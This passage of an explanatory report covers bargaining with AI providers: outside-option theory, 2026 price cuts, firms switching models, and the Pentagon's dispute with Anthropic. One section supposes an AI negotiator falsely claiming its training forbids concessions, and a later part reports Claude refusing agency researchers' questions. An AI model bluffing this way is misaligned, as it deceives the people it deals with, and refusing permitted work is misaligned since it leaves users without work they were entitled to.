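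The buyers offered more than the option was worth, but the extra shrank as the option's value rose. To test whether buyers resented the seller's decision to buy the option, Morita and Servátka ran other sessions in which a computer decided whether the seller got one. The comparison suggested that buyers saw the purchase as opportunistic only when the option was worth 65. A customer who keeps a second AI provider on standby could lose some goodwill in a similar way. But Morita and Servátka suspect the effect may be weaker when managers negotiate for firms, and an AI system may not react this way at all.

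### An AI that says it cannot concede

An AI might also tell a person that its training prevents it from accepting any deal that gives the person more than 10 of the 100 units. The claim could be true, since a developer can instruct a sales agent never to go below a certain price. A person who has no alternative and thinks the claim might be true may eventually give in. An AI that could concede therefore has a reason to make the same claim, and a person who suspects a bluff has a reason to wait, though both lose value during the delay.

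Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, showed that an outside option can remove the gain from pretending to be stubborn, provided the option is better than accepting the stubborn demand. Suppose leaving is worth 18, as in the example without binding bids. A person who becomes convinced that the AI will never offer more than 10 will leave and take the 18. An AI that is only pretending then loses the whole deal by being convincing, so it does better to stop pretending immediately. So a rival that could not raise an ordinary offer above 20 can still protect the person from being bluffed down to 10.

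This works only against demands that leave the person less than they would get elsewhere. An AI that knows leaving is worth 18 to the person might claim that it cannot offer more than 19, and the person would have no reason to leave even if they believed it. This bluff can still benefit the AI if some AI systems really are committed to that limit.

The second AI might make the same claim as the first, which seems quite likely if both systems had similar training or instructions. The person would then expect 10 from it, or 8 after the cost of moving, and would again have to choose between giving in and waiting. The option of switching is more useful if the person already has a firm offer from the second system, or at least good evidence of how it treats other people.

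*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested the theory with computer players. Subjects took turns making offers over a shrinking sum, as in the Oslo game. In some sessions they might face a computer player that always demanded 70 percent, and everyone knew how common these players were. In some sessions subjects could also leave with a third of the sum, which was too little to affect an ordinary bargain but more than the 30 percent the computer players left them.

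When computer players took part, the option to leave sharply reduced both delay and the imitation of their demands. Without them, it reduced only delay. Heggedal and colleagues think the subjects needed a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand. People outside a laboratory may not have one, especially when dealing with a new AI system. The subjects also left more often than the theory predicts, and some gave up money to avoid an unequal deal. As a result, the pairs did no better overall with the option than without it.

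The theory gives less definite answers when the setting changes. In *Optimally stubborn*, Sanktjohanser finds that any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium if a stubborn opponent is unlikely, while a high probability of one leads to either immediate agreement or long delays. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) has a result more favourable to customers. In its model, the seller knows neither how much the buyer values the good nor what the buyer could get elsewhere. If many different fixed prices are possible but a real commitment to any of them is very unlikely, the seller's price stays below the larger of two amounts: the buyer's lowest possible outside option and half the lowest value the buyer might place on the good. The buyer then accepts or leaves at once. If the lowest value is 60 and the lowest outside option is 10, even a customer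 who would have paid 200 pays less than 30.

Stubbornness can also weaken competition between two sellers who announce prices in advance. In *Searching a Bargain* (2009), a buyer can accept either seller's posted price or visit one seller to bargain for a lower price, and any of the three may be unable to change their offer. A range of prices remains possible even as the chance of stubbornness and the cost of moving between sellers approach zero. A person who collects bids from two AI systems may therefore pay well above the competitive price if each system might be unable to go lower.

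## Companies choosing between AI providers, 2025–2026

A company that buys AI work usually deals with a developer that has a price list. The main terms are the price and whether the company can use a model at all. By 2026, many companies could get similar work from several developers, which greatly improved their terms for some tasks. For other tasks, the alternatives were too weak to matter, and sometimes the developer raised its price or stopped selling.

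### Which work moved

Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant for executives, relied on models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In spring 2026 its founder, Flo Crivello, and his team of 25 began testing DeepSeek's V4, a Chinese open model, which anyone can download and modify. The team found that V4 handled inboxes, calendars, draft emails and meeting transcripts as well as Anthropic's Sonnet did, at a tenth of the cost. Lindy switched and, according to Crivello, saved millions of dollars, but it kept a more advanced Anthropic model for writing its own software.

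The Wall Street Journal reported this in June, in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Another startup in the article, Detail, looks for bugs in software, which is more difficult than clerical work. It moved 90 percent of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese family of models. Its founder said the company looks for cheaper ways to do a job once it has something that works well. So a difficult task may still be easy to move when the customer knows exactly what a good result looks like.

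Price lists are a poor guide to how much a company would save by switching AI providers. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. An Anthropic spokesman replied that companies increasingly look at the price of a finished task, and a stronger model may need fewer tokens to finish one.

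The cost of fixing mistakes also affects which model is the better buy. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per job and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while an expensive one costs $50 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If a failed job costs $100 to repair, the average cost per job, including repairs, is $41 for the cheap model and $55 for the expensive one. The expensive model is the better buy if repairs cost more than $140. A badly sorted email costs very little to fix, but a fault in a company's software can cost far more than $140.

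Many firms no longer choose one model for everything. They use software that sends each job to a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one if the cheap one gets into trouble. In the example, if the software could spot every failure, the average bill before repairs would be $21 instead of $50. The expensive developer would still charge its full price, but for only 40 jobs in every 100. Executives who use such tools told the Journal that they can cut the cost of some work by as much as 95 percent. (Using several systems at once also gives the customer an inside option in any dispute with one of them.)

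Two platforms that route requests to models from many developers have published figures on these changes. On Vercel, DeepSeek's share of usage rose from 1 percent in April to 17 percent in May. Open models as a group processed 13 percent of the text in April and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Customers were sending a lot of cheap work to open models and paying Anthropic high prices for the rest.

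OpenRouter, the other platform, said more than 500 organisations had swapped a proprietary model for an open one. Among its biggest spenders, use of open models grew four times as fast as use of closed ones between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. These figures probably overstate how readily the average company switches, since people use such platforms partly to make switching easy. Open models' share can also grow because companies use them for new work that no model did before.

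### The price cuts and their causes

The Journal also reported in June that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts ahead of similar cuts it expected from Anthropic. On 30 July OpenAI cut the prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models. The old and new prices below come from NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%*.

| Model | Price per million tokens sent to it | Price per million tokens it writes | Cut |
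|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (small) | $1.00, now $0.20 | $6.00, now $1.20 | 80% |
| Terra (middle) | $2.50, now $2.00 | $15.00, now $12.00 | 20% |
| Sol (largest) | unchanged | unchanged | none |

OpenAI attributed the cuts partly to lower costs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, the company said that Sol had improved the software on its chips, which reduced the cost of running models by 20 percent. It said Sol had also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If these savings are separate, they lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent in total, which would cover the cut to Terra but fall well short of the cut to Luna.

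Sol's unchanged price is even harder to explain by costs alone, because savings on shared infrastructure should have made Sol cheaper to run too. But Luna competed with very cheap Chinese models, while Sol's closest competitors included Anthropic's expensive Claude models. The pattern therefore looks more like a response to rivals, and OpenAI was already considering cuts in June with Anthropic's next move in mind. OpenAI may also have wanted to attract new uses of Luna, or may already have had a high profit margin on it. Without knowing OpenAI's costs for each model, we can't say how much of the 80 percent cut was due to rivalry.

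The two causes are also connected, because rivalry affects who benefits when costs fall. Suppose a customer and a developer have 100 units to divide. Without a rival, they split the total equally, so if the developer's costs fall by 10, the total rises to 110 and the customer gets 55 instead of 50. If a rival's offer is worth 60 to the customer, the customer gets 60 both before and after the saving, and the developer keeps all 10. The customer then gains only if the rival's offer also improves. So when a cheap open model is the alternative that determines the customer's share, a fall in the cost of running that model may benefit the customer more than a fall in OpenAI's costs.

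Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier. Yet by June Anthropic had raised the price of using Claude. The September cut came late in a quarter when its growth slowed to 45 percent, from 145 percent the quarter before.

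In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mostly to quality, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. On this reading, Anthropic made its cut when customers had better alternatives. The evidence is only suggestive, since the computing figure covers developing new models as well as serving customers and is a poor guide to the cost of an individual token.

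The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. Customers get the full saving only if they accept 2024 performance. Many instead moved to better models and gave them longer tasks, while developers replaced flat subscriptions with charges for usage. NDTV notes that the cost of completing a task was rising even as tokens got cheaper.

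### Customers who are free to go

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed computing bills with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If that happened, more customers would have a good enough alternative.

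So far, Anthropic's customers as a group have instead increased their spending with it. The prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had left or cut back. This can hide a lot of switching. If a firm's AI work grew twentyfold at constant prices and it then moved 55 percent of that work to other developers, its spending with Anthropic would still rise from $100 to $900.

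Customers who stay with the same developer change models quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Changing models therefore does not seem to be a great obstacle in itself, though a developer can make an upgrade much easier than a move to a competitor.

Leaving an AI provider at short notice is harder. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The same companies might manage a move within six months. Switching costs therefore depend partly on notice, and a customer who prepares before a contract expires has a better outside option than one who starts looking when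 the new price arrives.

Anthropic has prepared in this way as a buyer of chips. It can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, an ability it says "took years and significant investment to build". The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Mint, expects this to weaken Nvidia's pricing power, because a customer that can move its work "negotiates very differently" from one that can't. But moving between chips is still difficult, especially for training, and Anthropic continues to spend billions on Nvidia's. Lindy's team prepared similarly on a much smaller scale by building tools to test DeepSeek on their own tasks.

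A customer's bargaining position also depends on how much spare capacity the developer has. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of demand. If some of that capacity is idle, the developer saves almost nothing by turning a customer away, so it should accept a low price rather than lose the account. If other customers are waiting for the capacity, the developer can sell it to them instead. A rival's offer might therefore win a customer a discount only when the developer has capacity to spare.

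Most customers cannot negotiate. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 each accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over a year, and about 40 million smaller ones accounted for the rest. Small customers can only accept the listed price or leave. They benefit from a rival if the developer changes its prices for everyone because enough others leave or seem likely to. The executive Matt Rogers told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential". Yet Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also cites data from the company Ramp in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time that April.

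### Amazon weighs its alternatives

Amazon can negotiate with Anthropic over Claude's price. In June 2026 The Information reported that, after Anthropic raised that price, Amazon was considering OpenAI's models and its own Nova family for internal work. Techzine, citing the report, described cost as the motive and saw no sign that Amazon and Anthropic were falling out.

Amazon had two alternatives, its own Nova and OpenAI's models. Because Amazon owns Nova, it would not have to bargain with an outside supplier over the gain. Nova is worth whatever it can do for Amazon, less the cost of running it. Switching to Nova may not have been much of a threat, as Nova had attracted little visible use outside Amazon. OpenAI would want to be paid, but it had recently made its latest models available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. This made switching easier because Amazon could try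 them without moving any work off its own cloud.

However, Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. It had invested $8 billion, announced another $5 billion in April and could add up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial targets. If Amazon owned a tenth of Anthropic, for example, very roughly $1 million of every extra $10 million it paid for Claude would come back to it as a shareholder. A price rise would therefore hurt Amazon a little less than it would hurt an ordinary customer. Leaving would also be less attractive, since it would take business away from a company Amazon partly owned.

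Anthropic had strong reasons to keep Amazon happy. It had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, and 48 percent of its sales from January to September 2026 went through Amazon and Google. Because of these other dealings, Anthropic could make a concession that wouldn't show up in Claude's listed prices, such as letting Amazon earn more from reselling it.

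Techzine called the outcome unknown, and later events don't settle the question. Anthropic cut the price of Opus in September, but by then OpenAI had made its own cuts and Anthropic was having a weak quarter. Either could explain the change without Amazon. The report does show that a large customer thought its alternatives were worth examining, but not that they were good enough to use.

### Did Replit leave?

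Even a customer's announcement that it has left an AI provider can be hard to check. Replit, a platform for building software with AI, had long used Anthropic's Claude. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, then told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic, citing cost, partnership and performance. But a person familiar with the arrangement told TechCrunch that Replit and Anthropic were still working together, according to UA.News' *Replit CEO Amjad Masad says company has stopped working with Anthropic*.

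Replit's own publications made the claim look doubtful. A company blog post from late September listed Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models running in its product. Cadena 3's *Replit deja de colaborar con Anthropic* adds that a Replit employee was promoting Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on social media around the same time. Under30CEO mentions other coverage in which OpenAI had become the default on Replit while Claude remained available. That version, if correct, would fit most of the evidence. Replit could have ended a special partnership, or moved most of its work elsewhere, while still buying some of Anthropic's models.

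Anthropic can judge Replit's alternative better than the public can. It sees its own sales to Replit, so it would soon notice if Replit left completely. It has more trouble finding out how much Replit gains from OpenAI's models, which is what matters in a negotiation. Masad said that Replit tests models with a private benchmark and also publishes a public one, on which Sol and Astra do better at building applications from scratch. The private results and the price Replit pays OpenAI are much harder to check than the public scores.

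Moving part of the work to a rival can be more convincing than a public statement, which carries much less risk and so is weaker evidence that the alternative is good. If Replit really had made OpenAI the default, it would have risked annoying its users with worse results, which it would probably have done only if it expected to benefit. Anthropic could then have seen from its falling sales that the alternative was good enough for at least some of the work.

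### When the supplier leaves

The coding tool Cursor faced the opposite problem, because one of its suppliers, OpenAI, wanted to leave. Cursor became popular partly because programmers could choose among models from competing developers. In June 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. OpenAI's contract allowed it to reconsider if Cursor changed owners. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access and proposed doing so on 12 November, giving users 76 days' notice. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that this was the longest notice the agreement allowed.

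OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Musk had admitted in court that his AI company xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any future models, including Astra, even before the cutoff.

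A better rival offer would not have helped Cursor here. Such an offer can win a discount from a supplier that wants to keep selling, but OpenAI apparently thought it would lose more from the relationship than it earned in fees. If so, no price would have suited both sides, though a reliable guarantee against copying might have changed that. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said his team was talking to OpenAI to try to resolve the matter.

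Cursor's other suppliers could limit the damage. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5 percent. In the 100-unit example, an outside option worth 30 does not improve the deal for someone who can get 50 from the first developer. But if that developer refuses to sell, they get 30 instead of nothing. A customer may therefore have good reason to keep a mediocre second supplier, even if doing so would never win them a discount.

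Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists several ways for Cursor's users to adapt. They could switch to Claude, Cursor's own models or other developers' models. They could install OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as an extension inside Cursor. Or they could buy access directly from OpenAI, paying separately for what they used, and connect it to Cursor. This would work for chat and some agent work, but not for autocomplete or background agents.

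So the 5 percent is a poor measure of how much any one programmer would lose. Someone indifferent between GPT and Claude might barely notice, while someone who preferred GPT for a particular job could face extra bills and missing features. The figure also cannot include Astra, which Cursor's users never had through the agreement.

OpenAI's exit could also improve Anthropic's position with Cursor. Before the announcement, some people had feared that both developers would leave, but Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. If OpenAI leaves, Cursor will have one fewer alternative when it next negotiates with Anthropic, though it will still have its own models.

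Anthropic's customers found in summer 2026 that a supplier can be forced to withdraw its models. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic had been ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. He said teams that had planned for the loss of any model or supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

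## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over what the military could use Claude for, not over price. The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals and also blacklisted the company, so it used both an outside option and a threat. People did all the bargaining, and Claude was only the subject of it. The case is therefore some evidence of how a large customer deals with a developer, but very little evidence of how an AI system with aims of its own would bargain.

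### How the talks broke down

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Until early 2026, Claude was the only model the military had authorised for classified systems, where it was often used through software from the data company Palantir. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

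On 3 January 2026 US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether its model had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on the leadership's alarm at depending on one supplier "without another alternative". That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

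Anthropic would not give up its two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. The Pentagon replied that the exceptions had too many grey areas to be workable. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but would accept no limits beyond those in US law. One difficulty was that the military wanted to bulk-analyse data that companies sell, such as people's locations and web activity. It may do this even though it may not spy on Americans.

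*U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* describes the final week of the dispute. On 23 February xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for "all lawful uses". The next day Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to accept the same condition. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On Friday President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, and at 5:14 pm Hegseth announced the designation. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. When the US and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday, the military was still using Claude.

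Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on the 4th. That same day Michael wrote in an email, which Anthropic disclosed in a court filing, that "we are very close here" to agreeing on the wording. On the 5th he announced publicly that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had nearly reached a deal.

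### Could the Pentagon do without Claude?

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) first reported a Pentagon official's concession in February that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" for specialised government work. The remark could mean a small gap or a serious one. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, insiders told Axios that rivals might need months to come close to Claude.

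Even an equally good model would have taken time to install. Defense One (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily turn on a few other models, because integrating with classified systems takes so much work. An immediate exit would have left the military without a comparable model at the start of a war. The six-month phase-out avoided this by letting the Pentagon keep using Claude while it installed the rivals. Claude therefore served as something like an inside option for a customer that had already decided to leave.

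Forecasts for the move varied. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael was more optimistic, telling a defence conference that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and expected "minimal" disruption, though Breaking Defense notes that he also called Claude particularly good at coding.

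Staff and contractors gave a different account in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude used to do. Others were deliberately slow to switch, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting on a settlement before the deadline.

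By May the Pentagon had new agreements with large technology companies. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists eight firms with access to classified environments, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which also supply the computing that the models run on. On 10 September Michael gave reporters his own estimate that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

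MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven. The move away from Anthropic took about 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, over a month longer than he had allowed but much less than Saunders had feared.

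It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In the spring, one contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. They could both be right, since the models changed in between. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the switch had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that he was speaking as a military contractor. None of these people gave test results, and most had an interest in the answer. Michael was defending his own department's decision, and some of the contractors had to redo their work.

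One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. The comparison is weak evidence about the models, because the official blamed the government's platform, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

The Pentagon's outside option was much better in October than in February, mostly because the department had spent the intervening months preparing to use it. If it had done the same work in 2025, it could have entered the talks with a more convincing threat to leave. Michael more or less agreed, telling reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

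### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's annual revenue was about $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in a single year, it would have been about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, so even an excellent rival would have given the Pentagon little bargaining power over the company.

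The designation threatened much more, because Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling it chips. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions in Anthropic, might have had to give up their stakes. Several lawyers replied that the law covered only work on defence contracts, and the formal order was limited to the Pentagon's supply chain. Even so, insiders told Axios that a lasting blacklisting could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. A loss of $20 billion would be 100 times the contract's maximum value.

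The designation lowered Anthropic's disagreement point, which is the outcome it would face if negotiations failed. Anthropic would otherwise have gone back to its other customers, but the designation meant it stood to lose some of them too. A company that cared only about money might well have accepted "all lawful uses" to avoid losing them.

Anthropic instead said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and went to court. It may have expected judges to strike the designation down, which would have made the threat less frightening. Giving in would also have meant going back on Amodei's public commitment to the two exceptions. It might have hurt recruiting too, since many employees at OpenAI, which competes for the same engineers, had signed a letter supporting him.

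Anthropic has since claimed billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the sum. Some of the publicity helped the company. Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. It might have raised more without the designation, but investors evidently did not expect the loss of military business to ruin it.

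### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI also claimed that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, and urged the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. After criticism from inside and outside the company, Altman admitted that the deal had been rushed and had made OpenAI look "opportunistic and sloppy". He announced amendments on 2 March.

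| Issue | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI accepted, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | National security use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, subject to the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No domestic surveillance of US citizens, including through personal data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
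| Automated decisions | Not part of the dispute | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores |

The two are close on surveillance. The amended wording covers purchased data, one of the points on which Anthropic had held out, but only if the data is personal or identifiable.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its own policy, the contract would allow more. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not lift by itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of the company's own wording that week. Anthropic turned it down because it thought the department could still set the restrictions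 aside when it saw a need.

In July OpenAI described its contracts in stricter terms. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes a company statement that rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without the condition about existing rules. But this is the company's summary, and the contract's wording would matter more in a dispute.

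OpenAI also relies on controls outside the list of permitted uses. It runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety software and involves its own security-cleared staff. Michael had worried that a model might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, and this arrangement does not obviously rule that out. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a supplier writing its own exceptions into the contract than to the possibility of a refusal.

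The rival's terms were therefore better for the Pentagon, but by less than the slogan "all lawful uses" suggests. The department had to weigh that modest gain against the cost of removing Claude. A fairly small concession from Anthropic might have been enough to keep the Pentagon as a customer, which would fit with Michael's email of 4 March.

Michael has since described the gap as much wider. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are far broader than the two exceptions in the court opinion. In February Anthropic had said that its limits did not affect any current operations, and the military was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

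### The rival or the designation

Neither form of pressure made Anthropic give up its exceptions. When it refused on 26 February, xAI had already signed and Hegseth had already made his threat. The only concession recorded that week came from the Pentagon, which offered some of Anthropic's wording. The sides were apparently close by 4 March, but it isn't clear from the email who had moved. OpenAI's deal and the designation came within hours of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two had brought the sides closer.

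The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because other developers were willing to supply models for classified work. Without them, it would have had to keep Claude or do without. It could also have left without the designation, by ending the contract and moving the work. The evidence suggests that the rivals mattered because they gave the Pentagon another supplier, not because they got it better terms from Anthropic.

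The designation kept Claude out of other companies' work for the military, which cancelling the contract could not have done. Michael has defended it on those grounds, saying that a model is a risk to a supply chain full of weapons developers if they are not allowed to use it for their work. On this account, the designation was a precaution that the Pentagon would have wanted even if it put no pressure on Anthropic. But in February a senior official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price", which sounds much more like a threat.

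Carrying out the threat would hurt the Pentagon too, since the same official expected removing Claude to be an enormous nuisance. The Pentagon may have gone ahead because it was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. Punishing Anthropic might have discouraged the other developers from insisting on exceptions.

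OpenAI's amendments count somewhat against this explanation. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI got tighter limits than it had first accepted. OpenAI may have worried more about its staff and users than about the Pentagon. Publicly breaking with one supplier can also weaken a customer's bargaining position with the next. OpenAI's position was stronger by then because the Pentagon had just committed itself to removing its only established model and badly needed a replacement.

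### The courts and the position in late 2026

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, and found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company.

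The second law is a 2018 act on procurement security that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this law by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two rulings.

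Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the court found it reasonable to worry about a refusal during active operations. Anthropic later fixed the problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Such a refusal can change how much a customer wants the product, but Claude was not refusing in order to get better terms.

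The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

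Anthropic's relations with the White House have improved more than its relations with the Pentagon. Trump met Amodei twice in one week around the end of September and called him "great". But Michael said in March that "the talks are over", and on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he still called the company a supply chain risk. When asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war or supply chain activities, or for anything Anthropic refused to allow. That answer leaves more room for other uses than the department's October statement did.

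Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, any developer that refuses a Pentagon term will risk designation as well as the loss of the contract. The Pentagon also has several suppliers now, so replacing the next one that refuses would be easier than replacing Anthropic was.

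## Biased AI advisers competing for one user

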